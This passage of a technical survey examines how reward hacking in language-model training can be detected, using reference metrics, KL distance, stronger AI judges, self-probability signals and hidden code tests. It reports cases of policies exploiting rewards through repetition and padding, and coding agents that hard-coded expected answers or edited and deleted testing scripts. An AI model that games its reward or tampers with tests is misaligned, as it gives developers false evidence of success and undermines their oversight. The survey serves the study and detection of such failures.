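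An automatic fact check against web searches was more favorable to BLEU. The BLEU-trained policy scored 89.0 on one set of questions and 54.2 on another, compared with 87.0 and 50.5 for the policy trained on the reward model. The two scored nearly the same on a third set.

The policy didn't exploit BLEU in any obvious way. This is surprising because, according to Gehrmann, earlier researchers who used word overlap as a reward got models that wrote disfluent text with high scores. Chang and colleagues credit the difference to stronger starting models, better references and better training algorithms. Their runs were also short, at one pass through 5,000 prompts, and the starting models had a lot to learn from the references, so longer training might give a different result.

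One of their checks shows that a metric's agreement with users is a poor guide to how well a policy does after training on it. In smaller runs with 1,000 prompts, they used references from five models. Claude's references raised the larger Qwen model's benchmark score to 42.4, but Gemini's left it at 34.6, almost exactly where it started, even though BLEU with Gemini's references had agreed with users 69.5% of the time. Gemini's references averaged 670 tokens, while the policy could write at most 512 during training, so it could rarely avoid the brevity penalty. Across the five models, the correlation between agreement with users and benchmark scores after training was 0.34. Chang and colleagues call this moderately strong, but with five data points it is hardly distinguishable from zero.

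Combining the scores didn't help in training either. In the same smaller runs, a reward that averaged BLEU and the reward model's score reached 43.9, compared with 45.3 for BLEU alone and 44.1 for the reward model alone. The differences are small and may well be noise.

Changes in a policy's wording also don't always come from its reward. The BLEU-trained version of the larger Qwen model began 27% of its answers with "Certainly!", which occurs in fewer than 1% of the references. The version trained on the reward model began 35% with "Sure!" Chang and colleagues think GRPO amplified a latent tendency in the starting model. An opening like this would slightly lower BLEU in a monitored run, although it has little to do with quality or exploitation.

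The policy trained on the reward model would have been ideal for testing BLEU as a monitor, since all of its training prompts had references. Chang and colleagues published its benchmark scores but not its BLEU score, so their work doesn't show whether BLEU rose or fell.

### Other similarity rewards

Training on ROUGE-L and BERTScore was much less successful in the study by Li and colleagues. The rewards barely rose, by 0.05 for ROUGE-L and 0.25 for BERTScore. GPT-4 rated both 3B policies slightly below the starting model, while human raters judged them equal to it or slightly better. The published human averages don't entirely match the scores for the separate datasets, so small differences mean little. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GPT-4's ratings fell further, from 3.21 to 2.62 with ROUGE-L and 2.47 with BERTScore.

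The main difference from BLEUBERI is probably the starting point. BLEUBERI began with models that had little or no training in following instructions, so the references were worth imitating. Li and colleagues began with finished chat models, and many of their references were casual Reddit answers or the output of an older model. Supervised training on these references lowered the human rating from 3.21 to 1.93, which suggests the references were worse than what the model already wrote. A monitor based on them would therefore be prone to false alarms, as with the weak news references.

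Wang, Wong and Belkin (2025), in *RLSR*, rewarded answers for the similarity of their embeddings to those of stored answers:

$$r(y,y^*) = \frac{E(y)\cdot E(y^*)}{\lVert E(y)\rVert\,\lVert E(y^*)\rVert}$$

where $E$ turns a whole text into one vector. With one dataset, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's win rate on AlpacaEval, a benchmark with an AI judge, to 26.3%, compared with 21.0% for supervised training on the same answers. For Llama 3.1 8B it did worse than supervised training, at 11.2% against 14.9%. Wang and colleagues added a penalty for long repeated passages as a precaution, although training was stable without it. One of their two embedding models read only the first 512 tokens, which in principle left a policy free to write anything after that point. The answers got shorter on average, so the policies don't seem to have used this loophole.

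A divergence between BERTScore and a learned reward appears in work on *activation verbalization*. A model receives an internal activation that another model produced while reading a text, and tries to reconstruct the text, which then serves as the reference. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, scored reconstructions by whether a language model could answer questions from them, either about the gist or about a detail. They then trained with DPO on one score at a time:

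| Score used for training | BERTScore | Gist | Detail | Highly repetitive outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.424 | 0.254 | 0.335 | 0.8% |
| Gist | 0.348 | 0.363 | 0.422 | 3.1% |
| Detail | 0.364 | 0.324 | 0.405 | 1.5% |
| BERTScore | 0.423 | 0.247 | 0.332 | 0.0% |

Training on BERTScore produced no improvement, even in BERTScore itself. Training on the questions lowered BERTScore while the reconstructions apparently became more informative, so the drop looks like a false alarm. But the same language model supplied the rewards and the evaluation, so the improvement could partly be exploitation. Training on gist also raised the detail score, which makes exploitation only slightly less likely because the same judge grades both.

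Their longer runs, which used a combined reward for gist, detail, and matching names and numbers, give more reason for suspicion. For one model, four rounds of DPO raised the average question score from 0.473 to 0.587. Over the same rounds, the share of highly repetitive outputs, in which at least half of the four-token sequences are repeats, rose from 0.3% to 55.5%. Zhao and colleagues don't give BERTScores for these runs. So a fall in BERTScore after one round might have been a false alarm about the reconstructions at that point but also an early sign of later repetition.

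### How policies game similarity to a reference

*AffectGPT-RL* (2026) describes outright exploitation of a reward for naming the same emotions as a reference list. The metric ignored synonyms, so extra emotion words were not penalized and each one gave the model another chance of a match. The model learned to write long strings of them, and the researchers added penalties for length.

In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model wrote critiques of answers and was rewarded partly for their similarity to human critiques. With a recall-based similarity score, the model wrote far too many critiques, and its reward rose while its benchmark results got worse. The researchers also combined a learned reward with an $F_1$-based score, which should discourage padding, but late in a long run the model exploited this combination by repeating identical critiques. A prompted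 language model computed the similarity score and apparently gave credit for the same point several times. ROUGE and BLEU cap the count of each n-gram, so plain repetition raises their scores less.

*Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) describes a failure of embedding similarity, measured against the prompt rather than a reference. A model rewarded for correct and varied answers to math problems learned to give the correct answer and then add random text. When the researchers multiplied the reward for variety by the similarity between prompt and response, the model added random text that was superficially related to the prompt.

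References can also make a learned reward somewhat harder to exploit. *Echo-N1* (2025) compares two ways of using a reward model to train emotionally supportive chat. When the reward model scored responses directly, exploitation began after about 3,000 training samples. When it instead estimated the probability that a response was better than a fixed reference answer, exploitation still began, but only after about 4,000.

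### Why a reward can't also be the monitor

Developers continue to build reference metrics into rewards. *Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing* (2026), for example, uses BERTScore as one of four reward terms. This may improve training, but the developer can no longer use the metric as an independent check on the policy. If BLEU is the whole reward, a rising BLEU score shows only that the training algorithm works, because the score would rise whether the policy was learning to give better answers or to match n-grams.

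Including the monitor as part of the reward causes a milder version of the same problem. In the simple model from the translation experiments, the learned reward and the monitor each equal quality plus an error. If quality and the two errors are independent, each with a variance of 1, training on the learned reward alone raises quality and the monitor's score equally. If the policy instead trains on the average of the two scores, each increase of 1.5 in that average raises quality by 1 but the monitor's score by 1.5, because training now also favors outputs that the monitor overrates.

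The combined reward is still the better training signal in this model, since raising the learned reward alone by 1.5 would raise quality by only 0.75. The finding that BLEU and a reward model complement each other is therefore as good a reason for developers to keep BLEU out of the reward as to include it.

Computing BLEU on held-out prompts doesn't make it an independent check again. New prompts show whether the policy has memorized particular references, but the habits that exploit a metric usually carry over. A model that has learned to list many emotion words will also list them for new prompts, which will inflate its score there too. References from a different writer help only with errors that come from the first writer's style, not with weaknesses in the metric's formula.

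## Detection by stronger judges and held-out tests

Besides reference metrics, researchers have checked learned rewards with larger reward models, more expensive AI judges, the policy's own probabilities and, for code, tests hidden from the model. None of these studies reports ROUGE or BERTScore among its main results, so we can't compare reference metrics with the other checks on the same run. But the studies do show how early and how reliably a check can catch exploitation, which gives us a standard for judging reference metrics.

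### Gold reward models and the peak in quality

Human ratings are too expensive to collect at hundreds of points along a training run. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human raters. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of outputs. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, then optimized a policy against each proxy. The gold model defines true quality in this setup, so they could measure quality as often as they liked.

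With $d$ for the square root of the KL distance from the starting model, simple curves fit the gold score $R$ well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

The starting model's score is 0, and the constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. Roughly, $\alpha$ is how fast quality rises at first and $\beta$ is how strongly the proxy's errors pull it back down. Setting the derivative to zero gives the peak:

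| | Best-of-N | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance $d$ at the peak | $\alpha/2\beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ |
| Gold score at the peak | $\alpha^2/4\beta$ | $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ |
| KL distance at which the whole gain is gone | 4 times the peak's | 7.4 times the peak's |

Between the peak and the point in the last row, the policy gets worse but still beats its starting model, so a monitor that responds only to outright collapse would miss this decline.

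The peak under reinforcement learning is also hard to predict, because its KL distance depends exponentially on $\alpha/\beta$. Quality peaks at a KL distance of 55 if that ratio is 3 and at 148 if it is 3.5. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so their policies peaked later and higher. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Policy size mattered less, and policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL distance.

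Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. This is a much harder test than fitting results they had already seen. The reinforcement learning curve has an infinite slope at the starting point, so it can't be right near there.

They attribute the decline mostly to text unlike the proxy's training data, because quality would not fall if the proxy's errors were purely random, as in the simple model from the translation experiments. Stiennon and colleagues had already seen the same rise and fall in quality as judged by human labelers.

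A gold reward model also makes errors. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a small proxy choosing among 10 samples picked "A sponge," which got a gold score of 0.48. Among 100 samples it picked a description of a tornado (−0.34), and among 30,000 it picked an explanation of how potholes let water damage the road, which scored higher than the right answer (0.55). ROUGE with "A sponge" as the reference would have ranked these three correctly, since the riddle has one short answer. Gao and colleagues warn that their setup leaves out any mismatch between the gold labels and what people want, and that reward models may share errors.

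The pattern also appears in methods that don't train a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve found for reinforcement learning also fits methods like DPO when quality is measured by GPT-4's preferences. Correcting the training objective for length did not prevent the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

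### KL distance and outliers as warning signs

These curves suggest that KL distance could be used to warn of exploitation. It needs no references or judges, and developers usually log it already. For a given reward model and training method, a developer could measure the KL distance at the peak once and stop later runs at that distance.

As the summarization experiments suggested, the limit doesn't carry over to other methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning also needs far more KL than best-of-N to overshoot the peak. Changes unrelated to the reward can raise a policy's KL distance harmlessly, while a small, targeted change can alter its behavior a great deal. In their runs, a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given distance but not the gold score, so its effect was like stopping early. They caution that this result may depend on the training settings.

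Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how large the KL budget should be for a given amount of preference data. In their model, each possible response has a true quality drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, a fraction $p$ of all responses is relevant to any one prompt, and the developer has $M$ comparisons. No policy within a KL budget $K$ can then improve on the starting model by more than

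$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, further drift can't raise this ceiling. With 300,000 comparisons and an assumed $p$ of 0.01, the threshold is a KL distance of 8.7, and ten times as many comparisons raise it only to 11.0. The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of up to 4 billion parameters, and the results closely fit the predicted growth with the amount of data ($R^2$ of 97% to 99%). But nobody knows $p$ for a real dataset, so the result is more useful for deciding how much to raise a KL limit when new data arrives than for setting the first limit. Training that also changes the policy in ways irrelevant to the reward may need a larger KL distance to reach the same gain.

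Other detectors use the reward model's internal representations to find unusual outputs. Wang and colleagues' survey of reward hacking lists tracking this internal structure among the methods for monitoring during training. One example is InfoRM, a 2024 reward model that compresses each output into a vector and is trained to keep only the information that helps predict preferences. The vectors of over-optimized outputs tend to be far from those of the starting model's outputs. InfoRM's *cluster separation index* groups the policy's outputs into clusters, measures the distance from each cluster's center to the nearest output of the starting model, and adds up these distances, weighted by cluster size.

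An index like this still measures drift, though in a space that should be more relevant. Outputs could form a distant cluster because the policy has found a better style, and exploitation through ordinary-looking text might not produce such a cluster. Because the space comes from a reward model, the index could also miss exploitation that involves features the model wrongly learned to ignore.

### Stronger judges in rubric-based training

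A stronger judge measures quality more directly than KL distance does. Recent work tests this in rubric-based training, where each prompt comes with a list of weighted criteria, such as facts that a medical answer should mention. An AI judge decides which criteria a response meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. The training judge has to be inexpensive to run because it scores every response, but a developer can use a stronger one for occasional checks.

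In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions. The training judge was GPT-4o-mini in some runs and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in others. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same responses with the same rubrics, but only for evaluation.

Every 25 steps, they looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and asked what share of them all three panel members rejected. With $w_k$ for a criterion's weight, $N_k = 1$ if the credit is new and $J_k = 1$ if the whole panel rejects it, the *exploitation rate* is

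$$\frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}$$

summed over all criteria and test prompts.

| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

A rise in the rate at which the panel rejects new credits is more informative than the rate itself, because a judge that sometimes changes its verdict at random produces some rejected credits even if the policy isn't exploiting anything. The rate can also rise because real improvements run out, but that is a good reason to stop too.

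Results on HealthBench, an outside benchmark of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, support the alarm. The medical policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end.

In about a third of their mistakes, the judges accepted a response that met only part of a criterion. In another third, they credited something the response only implied, and in most of the rest they accepted text on roughly the right topic. A reference metric that counts matching words would have trouble with the same cases, because a response on the right topic shares much of its vocabulary with a correct one.

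A good judge can't make up for a bad rubric. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the panel of three models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics. Without them, the same panel preferred the starting model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for things a response should contain, and very little was for things it should avoid.

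No human raters judged which of the two verdicts was right, and Mahmoud and colleagues had checked the panel against human experts only on individual criteria. Still, the verdict without rubrics is easier to believe, because the responses had become much longer and contained more incorrect claims. ROUGE $F_1$ would probably have fallen too, as it would have for the 710-word answers in the experiment by Li and colleagues. A reference text could help detect this kind of failure, because a panel that uses the same rubric as the reward can miss the same problems.

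### Checking every 20 steps

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, used a similar check to time the decline. They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and scored it every 20 steps with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much per token. The test questions came from different datasets than the training prompts. Their remedy, rubric dropout, removes a random part of each rubric at every training step, so that no single criterion is a permanent target. These are percentages of the available points:

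| Policy | Test set | Training reward, steps 400–600 | Stronger judge, best checkpoint | Stronger judge, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | HealthBench-Hard | 98.0 | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Half of criteria dropped | HealthBench-Hard | 97.6 | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| Ordinary training | ResearchQA | 94.8 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Half of criteria dropped | ResearchQA | 95.7 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

In the ordinary medical run, the stronger judge's score peaked around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same test responses kept rising to 72%. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence of exploitation, since a constant bias in either judge couldn't make one score fall while the other rose. The best checkpoints with and without dropout were about equally good, so a developer who had used the stronger judge to stop the ordinary run in time would have gained little from adding dropout.

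The decline on HealthBench-Hard is only three points in a single run, so the 17-point decline on ResearchQA is much better evidence. Late in the run with the 17-point decline, the responses were also obviously flawed. Every response reached the length limit, and many consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists. Here again, a word count would have revealed the problem with very little compute.

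Both teams used GPT-4o-mini as the weak judge and took rubrics from the same collection, so their results are not fully independent. Both found that a weak judge's scores can keep rising long after stronger judges' scores have stopped improving.

### A signal from the policy's own probabilities

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a check that needs no judge. They put the rubric into the policy's instructions, let it write ten responses to each prompt, and then compute how probable the policy would find those same responses *without* the rubric. If $\ell_{\text{with}}$ and $\ell_{\text{without}}$ are the average log-probabilities per token, the *self-internalization gap* is

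$$\Delta = \text{average of } \big(\ell_{\text{without}} - \ell_{\text{with}}\big)$$

The gap is normally negative. At −0.2, the policy gives a typical token an 18% lower probability without the rubric than with it. As the gap approaches zero, what the policy writes without the rubric becomes more like what it writes with it.

Within each of the four main runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the gap peaked in mid-training and then leveled off or reversed, even though the training reward kept rising. It always peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score. That is close enough to have avoided most of the wasted training, but 100 steps is a wide margin in a run where quality peaked at step 200.

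The method doesn't transfer directly to ordinary RLHF, which has no written rubric to show the policy. It also measures how well the policy has absorbed the rubric rather than how good the responses are. In the runs with GPT-OSS-120B, the gap kept narrowing until the end, even though judges without a rubric preferred the starting model. Reference texts at least provide separate information about what a good answer looks like.

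### Locating the start of exploitation

To test whether a detector finds the right moment, researchers need to know when exploitation began. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore planted a known flaw in the reward. They trained Qwen3-4B on a judge's ordinary score plus a bonus of 0.5 for responses with a certain irrelevant feature, such as self-praise or a stock closing phrase. They used the ordinary score alone to measure quality.

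The researchers set the start of exploitation at the first step where the average bonus had passed a threshold and the feature had become common among high-scoring responses. They repeated this with 12 combinations of thresholds to get a range of starting steps. The policy exploited the bonus in six of eight runs.

Their detector is a language-model agent that searches the training log. It sees the prompts, rubrics, responses and total rewards, but not the separate bonus, and it can run its own statistics. For comparison, they had the same language model read three examples from each of 16 evenly spaced steps, one step at a time:

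| Planted flaw | Start of exploitation (range) | Agent's estimate | Step-by-step reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-praise, instruction following | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 332 |
| Favored words, instruction following | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 169 |
| Format, instruction following | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 283 |
| Closing phrase, medical | 91 (91–95) | 86 | missed |
| Tone, medical | 68 (68–79) | 75 | missed |
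| Self-praise, medical | 460 (460–466) | 454 | missed |

The agent was off by 20 steps on average. Most of that error came from the format run, where exploitation grew so gradually that its starting point is somewhat arbitrary. The step-by-step reader did much worse, but it processed only about a sixteenth as much text. The agent cost roughly five cents per run, and the step-by-step reader roughly a third of a cent.

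The agent reconstructed the start of exploitation from the complete log, including later events, so these figures don't show whether it could have given a warning in time. They also don't show how often it would raise a false alarm about a healthy run, because all six runs contained exploitation.

ROUGE would probably have missed several of these cases. Suppose a medical answer and its reference have 300 words each and share 120, for a ROUGE-1 $F_1$ of 0.400. Adding an eight-word closing phrase with no matches in the reference lowers the score to 0.395, a drop of half a point. Deutsch and colleagues found that ROUGE distinguished between summarizers hardly better than chance when their scores differed by about that much.

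Rewarding a small change in wording did disproportionate harm. Training without the planted bonus raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. With the bonus for a closing phrase, the score reached only 44.4, and with the bonus for self-praise, it fell to 36.1. On Arena-Hard, a general benchmark with an AI judge, some of the exploiting models' scores barely fell.

The policy also tended to find a flaw sooner if the rewarded feature already correlated with good responses early in training. This is a problem for monitoring in general, because the earliest exploits may be the ones that most resemble good responses.

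### Failures that averages hide

Most of these checks average over many prompts, and an average can rise while some responses get worse. Abahana (2026), in *When RLHF Fails*, therefore compares successive checkpoints one prompt at a time. The policies were about the size of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and the judge was a version of Claude that rated helpfulness from 1 to 10. Each change falls into a category according to whether the learned reward and the judge's score went up or down. These are the results for the most aggressive training, which used the algorithm PPO without a KL penalty:

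| | Judge's score rises | Judge's score falls |
|---|---|---|
| **Learned reward rises** | Stable alignment: 26 | Reward hacking: 37 |
| **Learned reward falls** | Proxy under-alignment: 30 | Optimization collapse: 27 |

In the other 136 changes, at least one of the scores stayed the same. The 37 cases of "reward hacking" make up 14.45% of the 256 changes. In an example from a similar run with a modified reward, the policy first named real tax software products but later recommended "UberTax" and "LyftTax." The learned reward rose, while Claude's rating fell from 6 to 2.

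However, the four categories are nearly equal in size. If the two scores rose and fell independently and at random, a split at least this uneven would occur about half the time. Abahana used a single rating per response, so some of these changes could be noise in the judge's ratings. The 14.45% is better read as the share of changes that fit the pattern of reward hacking than as the share in which the policy exploited its reward.

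In 3 of 12 training settings, the averages showed no reward hacking between any two checkpoints, but individual prompts did. One of these settings had only 1 such prompt-level change out of 128, which is weak evidence of a hidden failure. The other two had 12 out of 128 and 19 out of 256.

Abahana also trained a simple model to predict these cases from the previous checkpoint, using the scores, KL distance, response length, repetition and word variety. The model found 79% of them, but five out of six of its warnings were wrong. The same prompts appeared in its training and test data, so it might do worse on new ones. Such a model could help choose which outputs people should read. A developer could add per-prompt ROUGE scores to its inputs, although these would be far noisier than an average over thousands of prompts.

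### Hidden tests for code

For programs, a developer can write a fixed check with a clear right answer. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) gave coding agents 154 hard programming problems with a folder of test cases that the agents could read and edit, and held out up to ten more tests per problem. The agents were not trained in the study, but the visible tests stood in for the reward, and an agent could pass them by hard-coding the expected answers instead of solving the problem.

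The agents were OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI, running models from 2025. On the 145 problems with properly specified tests, their 435 solutions divide as follows (the counts follow from the published percentages):

| | Passed all tests | Passed visible, failed hidden | Failed visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate attempt | 258 | 4 | 132 |
| Reward hack | 1 | 2 | 2 |
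| Other misbehavior | 8 | 3 | 25 |

Five of the nine alarms in the middle column were correct. The other four were wrong, and each came from a program that failed just one hidden test.

The hidden tests missed three of Claude's programs, which passed every test with a shortcut that doesn't work in general, such as solving small inputs properly and returning a fixed answer for large ones. Gabor and colleagues class these as "heuristic solutions" rather than reward hacks, but they mislead a developer who trusts the tests just as a reward hack would. The shortcuts passed because the hidden tests came from the same collection as the visible ones and had the same gaps. In the only reward hack that passed every test, Gemini edited the testing script even though its program was correct. Gemini also deleted the script in five other cases, again after writing a correct program.

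Excluding Gemini's tampering, the hidden tests caught five of the eight shortcuts that passed the visible tests and wrongly flagged only 4 of 262 legitimate programs. If shortcuts and legitimate programs were equally likely beforehand, a flagged program would have about a 98% chance of being a shortcut. Eight cases is a very small sample, but no reference metric has come close to this result. In the translation experiment by Freitag and colleagues, for instance, BLEU fell both when quality rose and when it dropped.

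AI judges did slightly better still. GPT-5 read only the problem and the final program, and it caught every known case while flagging one legitimate solution to a properly specified problem. However, people mainly reviewed solutions that an automatic check had flagged, so a trick that fooled every check would not appear in these figures.

Hidden tests work well on the 145 properly specified problems because they accept any correct program, however it is written. The other nine problems lack this advantage, in most cases because several outputs are valid but the tests accept only one. A metric that compares a good summary with a single reference has the same flaw. Codex stored expected answers in four of these nine problems, Claude in three and Gemini in two. On the other 145, the three agents together did so only four times.

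## When a divergence points to exploitation

Seventeen cases from the experiments on summaries, translations, captions and chat show how a reference metric behaved while a developer optimized a learned reward:

| Case | Learned reward | Reference metric | Human verdict | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues, main policies | Reward model: up | ROUGE: slightly down | Better | False alarm |
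| Stiennon and colleagues, overoptimized policy | Reward model: up | ROUGE-1: roughly 0.4 → 0.1 (hand counts) | Worse | Correct alarm |
| Ziegler and colleagues, Reddit | Reward model: up | ROUGE: 10.6 → 11.2 | Labelers: better; researchers: fairly low quality | Unclear |
| Song and colleagues, 70B judge, three scores | AI preferences: change not reported | ROUGE-1: 0.453 → 0.419 | Better | False alarm |
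| Song and colleagues, 8B judge | AI preferences: change not reported | ROUGE-1: 0.453 → 0.435 | Better overall, less faithful | Unclear |
| Roit and colleagues, weak penalty | Entailment: 64% → 95% | ROUGE-1: 45.3 → 41.8 | Better | False alarm |
| Shu and colleagues, Japanese–English | BLEURT: 0.154 → 0.202 | BLEU: 28.8 → 20.8 | No detectable change | Unclear |
| Yan and colleagues, English–German | BLEURT: up 15% | BLEU: to zero | No ratings, but plainly broken | Correct alarm |
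| Freitag and colleagues, large model | BLEURT: 71.6 → 79.0 | BLEU: 34.3 → 25.4 | Better | False alarm |
| Freitag and colleagues, small model | BLEURT: 69.7 → 70.5 | BLEU: 32.2 → 21.8 | Worse | Correct alarm |
| Freitag and colleagues, large model | COMET-QE (2020): 36.0 → 60.6 | BLEU: 34.3 → 20.1 | Worse | Correct alarm |
| Freitag and colleagues, large model | COMET-QE (2021): 10.9 → 12.8 | BLEU: 34.3 → 15.2 | Worse | Correct alarm |
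| Kovacs and colleagues | MetricX-QE: improved | BLEU: 26.4 → 17.6 | Worse | Correct alarm |
| Cho and colleagues, CLIP only | CLIP score: 0.758 → 0.860 | CIDEr: 110.3 → 11.2 | Not rated in this experiment, but often ungrammatical, with repeated words | Correct alarm |
| Cho and colleagues, CLIP and grammar | CLIP score: 0.758 → 0.793 | CIDEr: 110.3 → 71.0 | Slightly better | Probably a false alarm |
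| *Positive-Augmented Contrastive Learning*, CLIP only | CLIP score: up | SPICE: 20.5 → 20.0 | No ratings, but 99% of captions ungrammatical | Miss, in practice |
| Li and colleagues, reward model | Reward model: up | Not reported | Worse | Unclear |

That makes seven correct alarms, five false ones, one miss and four unclear cases. These counts can't be used to estimate how often an alarm is right, because researchers tend to publish runs in which something striking happened. Misses are probably underrepresented, since a flat metric gives researchers no reason to look for exploitation. Four of the seven correct alarms come from experiments that chose among finished translations without training a policy. In the other three, training had produced visibly broken text, so none of the training runs shows a reference metric correctly flagging outputs that still looked normal.

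The relative size of the fall separates correct alarms from the other cases fairly well. Every fall of more than 40% was a correct alarm, while those below 30% were all false alarms, unclear cases or the miss. In between, BLEU falls of 32% and 33% were correct alarms, and a CIDEr fall of 36% was probably a false one. These limits are not reliable for other tasks, because they come from a handful of cases and from metrics with different scales. For example, a captioner that writes long, fluent descriptions can score zero on CIDEr.

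### Quality and everything else

Let $Q$ be the average true quality of a policy's outputs and $M$ their average score on the reference metric. A simple way to relate the two is

$$M = aQ + b$$

The slope $a$ is how much the metric rises with quality, and $b$ is everything else that affects overlap with the references, such as style, length and choice of words. Between two checkpoints,

$$\Delta M = a\,\Delta Q + \Delta b$$

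If $a$ is positive and $b$ stays constant, the metric falls only when quality falls. If training changes $b$, the metric can fall while quality rises, as long as $b$ drops by more than the gain $a\,\Delta Q$. The metric can also miss a drop in quality if $b$ rises enough to offset the drop, for example because a summarizer's outputs have grown closer in length to the references.

The two BLEURT cases from Freitag and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much quality and wording each affected BLEU. With the large model, BLEU fell by 8.9 points while the experts' grades rose by 0.20. With the small one, BLEU fell by 10.4 points and the grades fell by 0.76. If choosing translations by BLEURT changed $b$ by the same amount in both cases, the two equations give a slope of about 1.6 BLEU points per grade and a $\Delta b$ of about −9.2. So losing three quarters of a grade, on a scale from 0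 to 6, lowered BLEU by only about 1.2 points, while the change in wording lowered it by about nine. The assumption won't hold exactly, but it would have to be badly wrong for quality to account for most of the fall.

Yang and colleagues correctly argued that a constant bias can't make one judge's score fall while another's rises, because a constant $b$ cancels out of the difference between checkpoints. In their medical run, the gap between the weak and stronger judges' scores widened from 29 to 44 points. A fixed difference in strictness could explain the initial 29-point gap, but not the 15-point increase.

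The argument is less useful for a reference metric. Suppose the learned reward is $R = a'Q + b'$, with a positive slope $a'$. If $R$ rises while $M$ falls, at least one of $b$ and $b'$ must have changed, because otherwise quality would have to rise and fall at once. The divergence doesn't show which one changed. If $b'$ rose, the policy is gaining reward from something other than quality. If $b$ fell, the outputs merely look less like the references, which is what drift normally causes. Two AI judges that apply the same rubric are probably less sensitive to wording than ROUGE is, so a change in the weak judge's $b'$ is the more likely explanation for Yang and colleagues' result.

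The slope $a$ can also change. Stiennon and colleagues compared ROUGE with the combined judgment of at least three labelers, which is less noisy than a single label. ROUGE agreed with the labelers on 67% of pairs of summaries from the 6.7B supervised model, but on only 35% of pairs from the preference-trained policy. The standard errors are about 5 and 11 points, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance, though 35% isn't clearly below 50%. Once outputs are better than the references, $a$ may be close to zero, and then the metric is uninformative even if $b$ is constant.

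*Reward Under Attack* (2026) describes a way to separate the effects of style and content on process reward models, which grade the steps of a model's reasoning. Training raised the reward from 0.246 to 0.641, and rephrasing the trained policy's outputs lowered it to 0.472, so about 43% of the gain depended on wording. The rest of the gain wasn't necessarily an improvement either. In one training run, the reward rose above 0.8 while accuracy stayed near zero.

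A developer could use the same trick on a reference metric by having one fixed model rephrase both checkpoints' outputs before computing ROUGE. If the fall in ROUGE disappears, it came mostly from wording, and if it remains, it probably reflects content. The rephrasing model might also repair errors or drop details, so the developer should first check what it does to a few good and bad outputs.

### How much the meaning of a score varies between systems

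Von Däniken, Deriu and Cieliebak (2024) measured how differently a metric treats different translation systems in *A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics*. For each system $k$, they estimated a function $f_k(m)$, the average human rating of that system's translations with metric score $m$. If a metric treated all systems alike, a single function $f_G$ would fit them all.

It doesn't. On Chinese–English data from the 2023 WMT competition, an XCOMET score of 0.7 went with an average human rating of −5.2 for the best system and −10.2 for the worst (0 means no errors). XCOMET was the competition's best metric by correlation with human judgment. To summarize the problem, von Däniken and colleagues compute how far the ratings predicted from the metric miss each system's actual average:

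$$\text{ED}(k) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j} f_G\big(m_k^{(j)}\big) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j} f_k\big(m_k^{(j)}\big), \qquad \text{SysDep} = \max_k \text{ED}(k) - \min_k \text{ED}(k)$$

XCOMET underrated the best system by 0.82 and overrated the worst by 2.00, which gives a SysDep of 2.82. The systems' average human scores spanned only 4.47. SysDep was 3.87 for BERTScore, 4.23 for BLEU, and 4.53 for a dummy metric that scores systems by their names.

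BLEU's SysDep of 4.23 may mostly reflect how poorly it predicts the ratings of individual translations. A metric with no information would predict the same rating for every system, so its SysDep would equal the full spread of 4.47. BLEU's averages may still put the systems in roughly the right order, but a SysDep this high means that nobody can convert a BLEU score into a level of quality without knowing which system produced the text.

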